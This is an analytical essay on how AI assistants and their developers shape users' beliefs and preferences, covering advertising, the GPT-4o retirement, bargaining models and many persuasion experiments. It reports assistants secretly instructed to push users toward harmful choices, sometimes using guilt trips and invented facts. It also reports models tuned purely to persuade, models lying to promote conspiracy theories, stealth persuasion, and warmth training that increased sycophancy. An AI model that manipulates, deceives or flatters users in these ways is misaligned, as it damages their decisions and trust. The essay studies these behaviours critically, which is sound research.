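Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers collect preferences from a few thousand people and deploy the resulting model to billions. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the average produces a direct model, which the minority also has to use. A user can ask for caveats, and the memory feature may save her request, but she is still adjusting an assistant whose objective someone else chose. Gârbacea wants developers to learn each user's preferences instead, within fixed safety limits, but concedes that this risks manipulating people and locking in their values.

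The developer's advantage in data is large but incomplete. It could find that people who ask about work in March tend to ask about their partners in May, which no single user could discover, but it can't see the phone calls that the woman no longer makes. Showing users more of the data has mixed effects. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers showed participants the profile that a chatbot named Day had built of them, along with its strategies and conversational goals. Some participants felt empowered. Others became disenchanted, which suggests that part of the chatbot's appeal depended on people not knowing how it worked.

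Experiments matter more than data alone because they show what causes people to change. Most, such as tests of button colours, are harmless, but users rarely learn that they took part or what the company found out.

Companies can also change the terms after people have come to rely on a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024 (Digiday, *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*), and ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. Someone who dislikes such a change can cancel in a minute, but leaving is hard when a rival assistant would have to learn their history again and they have let the alternatives lapse. The woman would find it harder to leave in July than in January if her friend has stopped expecting her calls.

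### Behaviour modification as a product

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, made the best-known version of the complaint in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which predates ChatGPT. Zuboff argues that companies such as Google and Facebook collected far more data about people than they needed to improve their services. They used this "behavioural surplus" to predict what people would do, and sold the predictions to advertisers. Competition pushed them to make these predictions more reliable, and the most reliable way to predict what someone will do is to get them to do it. In her account, the companies therefore went from observing behaviour to shaping it with prompts, rewards and timing, and platforms now supply behaviour modification as a product.

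One of Zuboff's examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players into real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses could pay to become locations in the game, which brought players to their doors. The players enjoyed themselves and chose to walk there, but businesses had paid to influence their route. If assistants work the same way, an assistant can serve an advertiser without lying, just by being present while people make up their minds. The company learns how to influence people, who learn very little about the company, so there is little mutual learning.

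Zuboff has much better evidence that companies try to modify behaviour than that they succeed. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to see whether emotions spread between users. Showing people fewer positive posts reduced the share of positive words in their own posts by about 0.1%. The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's boasts about persuasion at face value, and that the companies' real power comes from monopoly. If Doctorow is right, competition would remove much of that power, but if the techniques do modify behaviour, they would still work for a smaller company.

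### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a way to measure what Zuboff and Doctorow disagree about. A firm's performative power is the largest average change that it could cause in the people who use its system:

$$P = \sup_{a \in A} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[ d(z_i, z_i^a) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users and $A$ is the set of actions open to the firm. The term $z_i$ describes user $i$ as things are, $z_i^a$ describes the same user if the firm takes action $a$, and $d$ is the size of the difference. The formula averages that difference over all users (and over chance) for the action that makes the average largest.

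Suppose an assistant has ten users and $z$ is the number of minutes a week each spends on personal questions. The developer could make one of two changes. If the assistant ends every answer with an inviting question, five users spend 20 more minutes and five don't change, so the average change is 10 minutes. If it suggests calling a friend instead, two users spend 40 fewer minutes and eight spend 5 fewer, so the average change is 12 minutes. The developer's performative power is the larger of these averages, 12 minutes, even though a developer that wanted more use would pick the inviting question and the larger change might be good for the users. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm and treat high performative power as a reason to investigate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that the legal relevance of performative power depends on how an investigator specifies its terms.

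Hardt and colleagues give a real example, using figures from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the base rate of about 0.0233. Since the firm decides the order, it has at least that much power over clicks. This effect is far larger than Facebook's effect on emotional words, but clicking on whatever comes first is very different from wanting something new.

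The concept helps to separate serving preferences from steering them. A firm can fit its model to people as they are, or it can choose the model that gives the best results after people have reacted to it. Choosing versions by randomised trial is the second approach, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra gain from steering is at most $4LP$, where $L$ is how strongly the firm's results depend on changes in users' data. A firm that can't change its users therefore gains nothing by trying, and the incentives that training creates matter only to the extent that the developer has the power to act on them.

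In their theoretical model, personalisation increases performative power, while competition and good alternatives reduce it. Suppose a video maker gains 10 from a high ranking on one platform and could get 8 elsewhere. She will give up at most 2 to suit the platform's algorithm, and nothing if she could get 10 elsewhere. Under certain conditions, two interchangeable firms competing for the same people have no performative power. A firm can push everyone to their limit if it sets a separate rule for each person, but only some people if it applies the same rule to all. This complicates Gârbacea's proposal, because an assistant that learns individual preferences serves minorities better but also gives its developer more power over each user.

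The result about competition supports Doctorow, but it fits assistants imperfectly. The video maker knows what the platform wants and works out whether adapting is worth it, whereas the woman made no such calculation when she got used to asking the assistant first. A rival app limits what she will knowingly put up with, but it does much less to limit changes she doesn't notice. Her alternatives can also get worse because she uses the product, which increases the developer's power without any change to its algorithm.

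### Memory, warmth and agreement as settings

A developer can influence users without deciding what they should believe, by setting how much the assistant remembers, how warm it sounds and how readily it agrees. *Playing with the dials of belief* treats an assistant's answers as testimony. It argues that settings such as memory and interpersonal manner affect how much weight a person gives that testimony when updating a belief (its "precision").

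In the simplest version of such updating, the new belief is a weighted average of the old one and the testimony. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 20% chance of getting a job and the assistant tells her it is 80%. If she gives both figures equal weight, she moves to 50%. If the assistant's warmth and its memory of her career lead her to give its figure three times the weight of her own, she moves to 65%, although the assistant's words are the same.

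*Playing with the dials of belief* compares these settings to drugs that alter how the brain weighs social evidence. It suggests that clinicians might use the settings to support someone's wellbeing, and that others could use them to radicalise people or persuade them politically, so it matters who controls them. These effects are hypotheses based on clinicians' descriptions of delusions that seemed connected with long chats, and on users' reports of milder shifts in conviction. These accounts can't show that a setting caused the change, since people who are already becoming deluded may chat for longer.

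The evidence is firmer on how warmth affects the assistant's answers. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study that retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on medical questions, false information and conspiracy theories, generating more than 400,000 responses. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that the warm versions were about 40% more likely to reinforce a user's mistaken belief, and that the effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. Versions trained to be colder performed as well as the originals or better.

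This study measured the answers, not what readers later believed, so it supports only half of the hypothesis. It also suggests that developers control these settings less precisely than the word "dial" implies. A company that wanted only a friendlier tone would also have increased agreement with mistakes.

### Advertising as a second aim

Advertising gives the developer a reason to influence users that is unrelated to the quality of the answers. By 21 October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT and OpenAI was extending ads to 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) notes that the ads appear only on the free plan and the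 cheap Go plan. OpenAI says free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer daily messages.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate from answers, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience above revenue. If it keeps these promises, advertisers cannot pay to influence the advice the woman gets about her job.

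The conversation still affects which ad she sees, because the system uses its context and intent and, if ad personalisation is on, selected signals from her wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or have OpenAI optimise a campaign for a result such as a purchase. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system "aims to maximize both advertiser and user value". Often an ad serves both, as when someone who needs a tent sees an ad for a good one, but the two aims conflict when the best advice is to borrow a tent from a neighbour.

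OpenAI seems aware of the danger. Its *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability, and the company says it has safeguards to keep ads out of sensitive contexts. But users can't confirm from an answer alone that no commercial aim influenced it. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that people who take practical and personal advice from language models are vulnerable to subtle steering towards hidden incentives. Advertisers also want to know whether their ads work, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports pilots of regional tests, which typically show ads in some areas but not others and compare sales.

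The separation between ads and answers will be harder to maintain when an assistant acts without being asked. OpenAI's "dots" suggest outings and can buy things once the user approves. The company has not ruled out ads in them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, though OpenAI says it doesn't use information from a user's dot to target ads. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that the company is also exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT.

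Other companies have made different choices about ads. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, still rejected them after it listed on the stock market. Microsoft has shown ads in its Copilot assistant since 2024, and Google shows them in its AI Mode for search but has said it has no plans for them in its Gemini assistant, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*. Zuboff's argument therefore fits some assistants much better than others. A subscriber is the company's customer, though a company that relies on subscriptions also gains when people find it hard to stop using its assistant.

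### Teachers, doctors and customers who can leave

A relationship can be unequal without being manipulative. A doctor knows more than her patients, sees many more cases than any of them, and decides which treatments to offer. A teacher sets the syllabus, marks the work and often hopes to change what pupils care about. People generally want teachers and doctors to have this power, so a developer's control of the objective can't by itself make an assistant manipulative.

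The power is acceptable partly because of its aim. A good teacher tries to become unnecessary, which few companies want for their products. The power also comes with outside checks, such as inspectors, colleagues and second opinions. If a drug company pays a doctor to prescribe its pills, most people think the patient should know. The comparison therefore justifies a developer's power if the developer rewards answers that leave users better able to write the next difficult email themselves and lets outsiders confirm this, but not merely because it knows more than its users.

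Users can also push back by leaving or by staying and complaining, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Anthropic told investors that many customers can cut their usage or terminate at short notice, and Digiday reports that 80% of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its services. Anthropic therefore has good reason to listen to them.

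But customers punish only the faults they notice. The woman would soon drop an assistant that ruined her emails. She is much less likely to drop one that has slowly lowered her standards for advice, because she would judge it by those lower standards. Ratings have the same weakness, and in April 2025 they probably helped make GPT-4o more flattering. Users' ability to leave or give feedback should therefore protect them from incompetence much better than from unwanted changes in their preferences.

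### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said it was like losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It went ahead despite renewed protests.

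In August, users got one of the world's most valuable private companies to reverse a decision in less than a week, without help from a court or regulator. They also influenced the design of the next model. Some objected because they had built their creative work around GPT-4o and needed time to move it. On this reading, the developer controls the objective only as long as its customers put up with the results.

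The episode could equally show that the product had created users' attachment to it. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on people's approval and had already withdrawn one version for flattery. Users then demanded the return of a warmth that the company had chosen. If months of warm answers produced that demand, giving in to it did not limit the developer's influence.

Both readings are probably right about some of the users. The protest put pressure on OpenAI, whatever had caused users' preference for GPT-4o. The 0.1% figure doesn't show how deep the attachment went, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and a warmer GPT-5 may have given many others what they had missed. Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users can be several hundred thousand people. They got about two weeks' notice, and OpenAI made the decision both times. Users had power in August because many paying customers complained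 together, and by February too few of them were still complaining.

### Can bargaining theory explain changing preferences?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether needing each other is enough to keep relations between people and AI good for people. Mutualism is the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. It differs from mutual learning, because both partners can gain even if neither understands or corrects the other. The argument has four premises:

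- Mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
- They are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them.
- As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
- The AI stays sufficiently aligned only while someone reliably sanctions misaligned variants, for instance by retiring them or by taking their custom elsewhere.

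Mohseni concludes that mutualism is no substitute for alignment, and that as AI grows more capable, mutualism lasts only as long as the sanctions do. The first premise is a definition. The second and fourth are results in a mathematical model, and the fourth assumes that variants which keep more resources spread faster. The third is an assumption about the future, and it doesn't describe today's assistants well, since their developers still need users' money and data.

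In the model, humans and an AI divide a stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most the share of its output that depends on them. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that humans need a quarter of the stock to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce 60% of its output without humans, it would give them as much as 40%, and a deal that benefits both sides is possible. If it could produce 80% alone, it would give them at most 20%, which is less than the quarter they need.

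Mohseni's most useful point for assistants is that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargain failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. This point doesn't depend on superhuman AI. In January the woman had a friend to call. If she quits in July, she may have neither the assistant nor, at first, the friend, so staying can be sensible even if she would have been better off never starting.

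Another result is that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. A single user among 1.2 billion is in much the same position, while the subscribers who protested together in August 2025 were harder to replace. Mohseni also notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. For today's assistants that is the developer, so the question is how much the developer needs or cares about its users.

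The argument applies much less well to preference change, because the model assumes that human payoffs are fixed, so the AI can affect how much people get but not what they value. An assistant that influences preferences could leave the woman better off by her July standards and worse off by her January ones, and the first premise doesn't determine which standards to use. Allowing preferences to change would probably make the weaker side's position worse, since a developer could then keep a user satisfied by getting her used to less, as well as by offering her more.

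## How far do assistants change beliefs and values by what they say?

A developer that controls an assistant can use it to influence users' opinions only if what the assistant says can change their minds. Experiments show that it can, at least for a while and in conversations that researchers paid people to have. Most of these researchers call any intended shift in opinion "persuasion", whether or not it came from reasons that people could assess, so the term covers some cases that philosophers would call manipulation.

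### Open argument about politics

Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. For the *Nature* study, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked voters to explain which candidate they preferred, gave the explanation to a chatbot, and had the two chat for about six minutes. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot promoted. Before the 2024 US election, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Donald Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland in 2025. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes Rand as saying that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries, and one in 25 in the US, changed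 how they said they would vote. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

In the much bigger *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

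The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence increased its effect by 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it details about the person added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This is mildly reassuring about memory features, but the details were only the person's opinion, their explanation of it and some demographic facts, which is far less than months of private conversation contain.

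Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised models for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, had the assistant write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point belief change produced by two open-source models, and about 0.6 points to the 9.8-point change produced by commercial models. A model trained on approval might change its users as a by-product, but this method selected replies specifically to change users' beliefs.

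The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Chatbots that used more facts in their arguments tended to be less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Most of the claims researchers checked in the *Nature* study were accurate, but chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. One of the researchers says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on true claims can also mislead by leaving things out.

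Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers both studies good news for human rationality because evidence and argument were crucial to changing people's minds. That seems right about how people respond, but it doesn't mean they end up better informed. Nobody can check 20 claims in nine minutes, and a person who changes her mind because of an invented statistic is responding sensibly to false information.

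Later experiments tested AI against stronger opponents and measured actions as well as attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the models moved people's views about five points further than the debaters and professional canvassers did, and got people to give more real money to charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a shift on a 100-point attitude scale is a poor guide to what someone will do.

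### Conspiracy theories and warnings

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. When participants were told beforehand that it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the chatbot had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was clearly weaker only when the chatbot was forbidden to use evidence.

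This seems close to persuasion in the philosophers' sense, and it works even when the chatbot has no well-established rebuttal to repeat. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes tests with 1,514 Americans soon after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could counter conspiracy theories about both events while investigators still knew little.

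But the same technique can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information prevented most of it. So users respond to evidence but cannot easily tell good evidence from bad, and the effect on their beliefs depends heavily on the developer's instructions.

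Other experiments found that warnings do weaken persuasion, depending on what people learn from them:

- Labelling a policy argument as AI-written made no meaningful difference in a survey of 1,601 Americans, whose support shifted by nearly ten points with or without the label (Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*).
- A general warning before a persuasive chat cut its effect by about 46% across two studies, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).
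- Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect in a British experiment of July 2026, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).
- Telling people that the model was biased against their party cut its effect by 28% among 2,144 participants, as *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports.

The part of an effect that disappears after a warning wasn't necessarily manipulation, nor the rest persuasion, because a warning can make people less responsive to reasons as well as harder to fool. In the study of perceived bias, the model was told to be truthful and to argue for the consensus view among academic economists, so some of the people who discounted its arguments after the warning were probably discounting good ones.

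### Moral judgements two weeks later

Moral values are supposed to be more stable than political opinions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

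Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, among the 47 people who came back, the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time, but neither follow-up rating differed significantly from the one taken right after the conversation, so the results support only the claim that the change lasted two weeks.

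A more serious problem with the design is that unusually high or low ratings tend to drift back toward a person's usual rating, with or without a chatbot. Someone who rates an act 8 on a harsh day will probably rate it closer to her usual 7 the next time. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same direction they would have drifted anyway. The control ratings averaged near the middle of the scale, where such drift mostly cancels out. The researchers report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness, and a larger study that randomly assigned the direction of the push would be more convincing.

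They also infer that participants were unaware of the attempt, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to change their mind. The effect also did not extend reliably to how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. It may be safer to say that the chatbot changed people's opinions of particular acts than that it changed their values.

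### Summaries and writing suggestions

An assistant can also change opinions without arguing for anything. In a Yale study with 1,912 participants, reading GPT-4o's default summaries shifted people's opinions compared with reading Wikipedia's text, even though no one had told the model to persuade. A user who asks for a summary to save time has no particular reason to wonder what a different summary would have emphasised.

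Writing assistants also suggest words that users adopt as their own. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes experiments in which about 2,500 people wrote about political issues with help from an AI that researchers had biased. The AI leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. On each issue, participants' views moved towards the AI's position, and they moved further than when people saw similar suggestions as static text.

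Warnings didn't reduce this shift, whether they came before or after the writing. This differs from the results on political chats, perhaps because a warning helps people dispute an argument, and a writing suggestion contains nothing obvious to dispute. Someone who accepts a suggested half-sentence in favour of fracking has, in a small way, made the case herself. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the finding that static text had a smaller effect.

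### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that worked against their users. They gave 233 participants hypothetical problems about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included needlessly expensive products and unhealthy ways of coping, such as self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to one secretly instructed to promote a harmful option, and some to one given both that instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

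In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the secretly instructed assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the figures were 61.4% and 28.3% (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which doesn't change the conclusion). The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. A developer or advertiser therefore wouldn't need expertise in psychology, because a model with a hidden goal can find a method without being given one.

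More than 85% of people who used the secretly instructed assistant called it helpful. Without being asked, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the financial problems and 8.1% in the emotional ones, though more may have noticed and not mentioned it. The decisions were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by trusting bad advice and had little reason to check it against another source. People about to spend their own money would probably check more. But the imaginary setting doesn't easily explain the gap of about 30 percentage points between assistants, because all the participants faced imaginary decisions and only some of them got a dishonest assistant.

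### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All these experiments put the topic in front of people and measured the effect of a short encounter. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came much closer to ordinary use. The experiment had 3,160 participants, and Kalla preregistered it, which means recording the plan in advance so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Chance assigned each participant to one of three groups:

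- The first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them.
- The second had an unmodified chatbot.
- The third had an unmodified chatbot and then one conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If views follow a bell curve, the first shift would move a person from the middle to beyond 51% of people, and the second to beyond 64%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, stealth persuasion moved answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

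The stealth effect may be hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, but that can't explain most of the gap. If it faded as quickly as the effect of the British conversations with GPT-4o, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

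Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Others had reached similar views from different evidence. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) argues that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods but not dramatically so. Tadepalli points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies have had this technology for some time, and that there is no evidence of it working outside studies.

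The average effect in Kalla's experiment depends on both how often the policy came up and how much the chatbot persuaded people when it did. If only one participant in ten ever mentioned the policy, and the chatbot moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, the average over everyone would be 0.034, even though the chatbot was nearly as persuasive with those people as the open conversation was. If everyone discussed the policy each week, the same average would mean that the chatbot's arguments had little effect.

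This distinction matters little for a political campaign, which cannot make people raise the subject in either case, but much more for personal advice. The woman in the six-month example asks about her colleague, her job and her partner unprompted, so an assistant that tried to influence her on those subjects would already have her attention.

### Do small influences add up?

Much of the concern about assistants is that influences too small to notice in any one conversation will accumulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that repeated reassurance, selective exposure and growing personal profiles may gradually weaken people's independent judgement, even if no single event is clearly harmful. It presents these as mechanisms to investigate and doesn't claim that repeated use is harmful.

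*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises laboratory research by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people interacted repeatedly with an AI. The participants did not realise how much the AI had contributed. However, they were exposed to its influence repeatedly, whereas in ordinary use a subject may come up rarely.

Kalla's result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that any small push becomes a large one if it continues long enough. If the effect grew by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and never faded, it would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of one open conversation. If only 40% of it survived each month, roughly as in Britain, it would level off at around 0.04 standard deviations, because each new push would do little more than replace what had faded. Repetition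 produces a large effect only if the influences also last, come up often, or build on each other as they did for Glickman and Sharot.

The result leaves other versions of the claim untested. Newspapers, relatives and politicians can counteract what a chatbot says about economic policy, but a user may hear from nobody except her assistant about whether she is too apologetic at work. Her beliefs about herself might shift more or less easily than opinions about tariffs. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, whereas people may keep an assistant for years, and it measured attitudes to a policy rather than changes in whom people turn to for support, which can happen without any argument.

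It also matters whether an assistant challenges or reinforces what people already think. Kalla's chatbot argued against people's existing views, whereas the usual complaint about assistants is that they agree too much. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with 616 people, most of whom had a single voice conversation with an AI. Sycophancy affected how they experienced the conversation but not how far their opinions changed. Nobody has yet run an eight-week experiment in which the assistant agrees with everything the user says. An audit of personalised election answers in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) found only a slight lean towards users' own parties, which may have been due to chance.

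Small effects could also add up across people. A shift of one percentage point might decide a close election if an assistant with a billion users pushed all of them the same way. Kalla's chatbot pushed people on each side towards the other, so its effects on an actual vote would partly cancel out, but a developer with a political aim would design one to push everyone towards the same side.

### A large effect can be persuasion and a small one manipulation

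The stealth chatbot in Kalla's experiment is a better candidate for manipulation than the open conversation, even though the open conversation moved people about ten times as far. The stealth chatbot concealed its aim, and participants who asked about economic policy had no reason to expect it to argue against them. Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation also requires exploiting some weakness in how people decide, and whether the chatbot did that depends on how it argued. If it used accurate evidence, it gave participants reasons they could assess, and its fault was hiding why it chose those reasons.

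The open conversations about politics and conspiracy theories are mostly persuasion when the evidence is accurate. They become trickery when a model invents evidence, even if everyone knows which position it is arguing for, so a single conversation can contain both. Klenk's account implies a harsher judgement of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues optimised for persuasion. On that account, a procedure that picks the reply with the largest predicted effect is manipulative even when the reply is sound, just as the charity is manipulative when it sends out whichever appeal raises the most money.

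Writing assistants are harder to classify. Participants who were warned knew about the bias, so the influence was no longer fully hidden from them, but their views shifted anyway, and presumably few of them weighed an argument. This could still count as manipulation on accounts based on bypassing or indifference. No one was using the default GPT-4o summaries to persuade, so whether they count depends on whether manipulation requires intention, as with unplanned flattery.

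The assistants with hidden aims come closest to satisfying every account of manipulation. Sabour and colleagues gave them a secret goal that conflicted with the user's interests, and the version with psychological tactics sometimes fabricated information. It also used guilt trips in about 5% of its replies to the emotional problems, so it applied pressure as well as trickery. The assistants' advice would have been no more innocent if every participant had ignored it, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. The number of people who switched to a harmful option is instead useful for estimating how much damage such an assistant could do and deciding how much effort to spend on preventing it.

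## Does repeated use change what people prefer without any argument?

A user can come to prefer an assistant to her friends even if it never argues that she should. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a trial close to the six-month example. Working with OpenAI, they asked people to talk to ChatGPT (then using GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to receive daily prompts about personal matters, receive daily prompts about other subjects, or talk about whatever they liked.

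Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human or both. Among the 981 people in the final analysis, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Most people still wanted a human at the end, and the totals don't show how many replaced one with the other. The change depended heavily on what people had talked about:

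| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Adjusted for people's first answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group became clearly less likely to choose a human. The open-ended group most resembles ordinary users. Fewer than 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose nearly as much.

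The non-personal group used the same product every day for a month and didn't change, so familiarity with the app is not enough to make people want to confide in it. This doesn't rule out habit, because a habit of asking ChatGPT about history might not carry over to asking it about a marriage.

Shi and colleagues also used language models to count 13 behaviours in the conversations, and 12 of them predicted both a preference for AI and a lower preference for humans. When the model validated a person's feelings one standard deviation more often, that person's odds of choosing AI afterwards were almost twice as high. Sharing problems and seeking support were similarly linked to choosing AI. The model's expressions of empathy best predicted not choosing a human. But nobody randomised these behaviours, and someone already warming to the chatbot will probably tell it more and get more validation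 in return.

The trial had no group that went without AI, so the overall rise could partly reflect something else that happened that month, or the effect of answering the same question twice. The differences between topics are better evidence, since all three groups lived through the same month. Dropout could still bias those differences, because only 1,394 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the four weeks, and further exclusions left 981. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group, the effect would look bigger than it was. The trial also measured what people said they would do and did not track behavior such as calls to friends.

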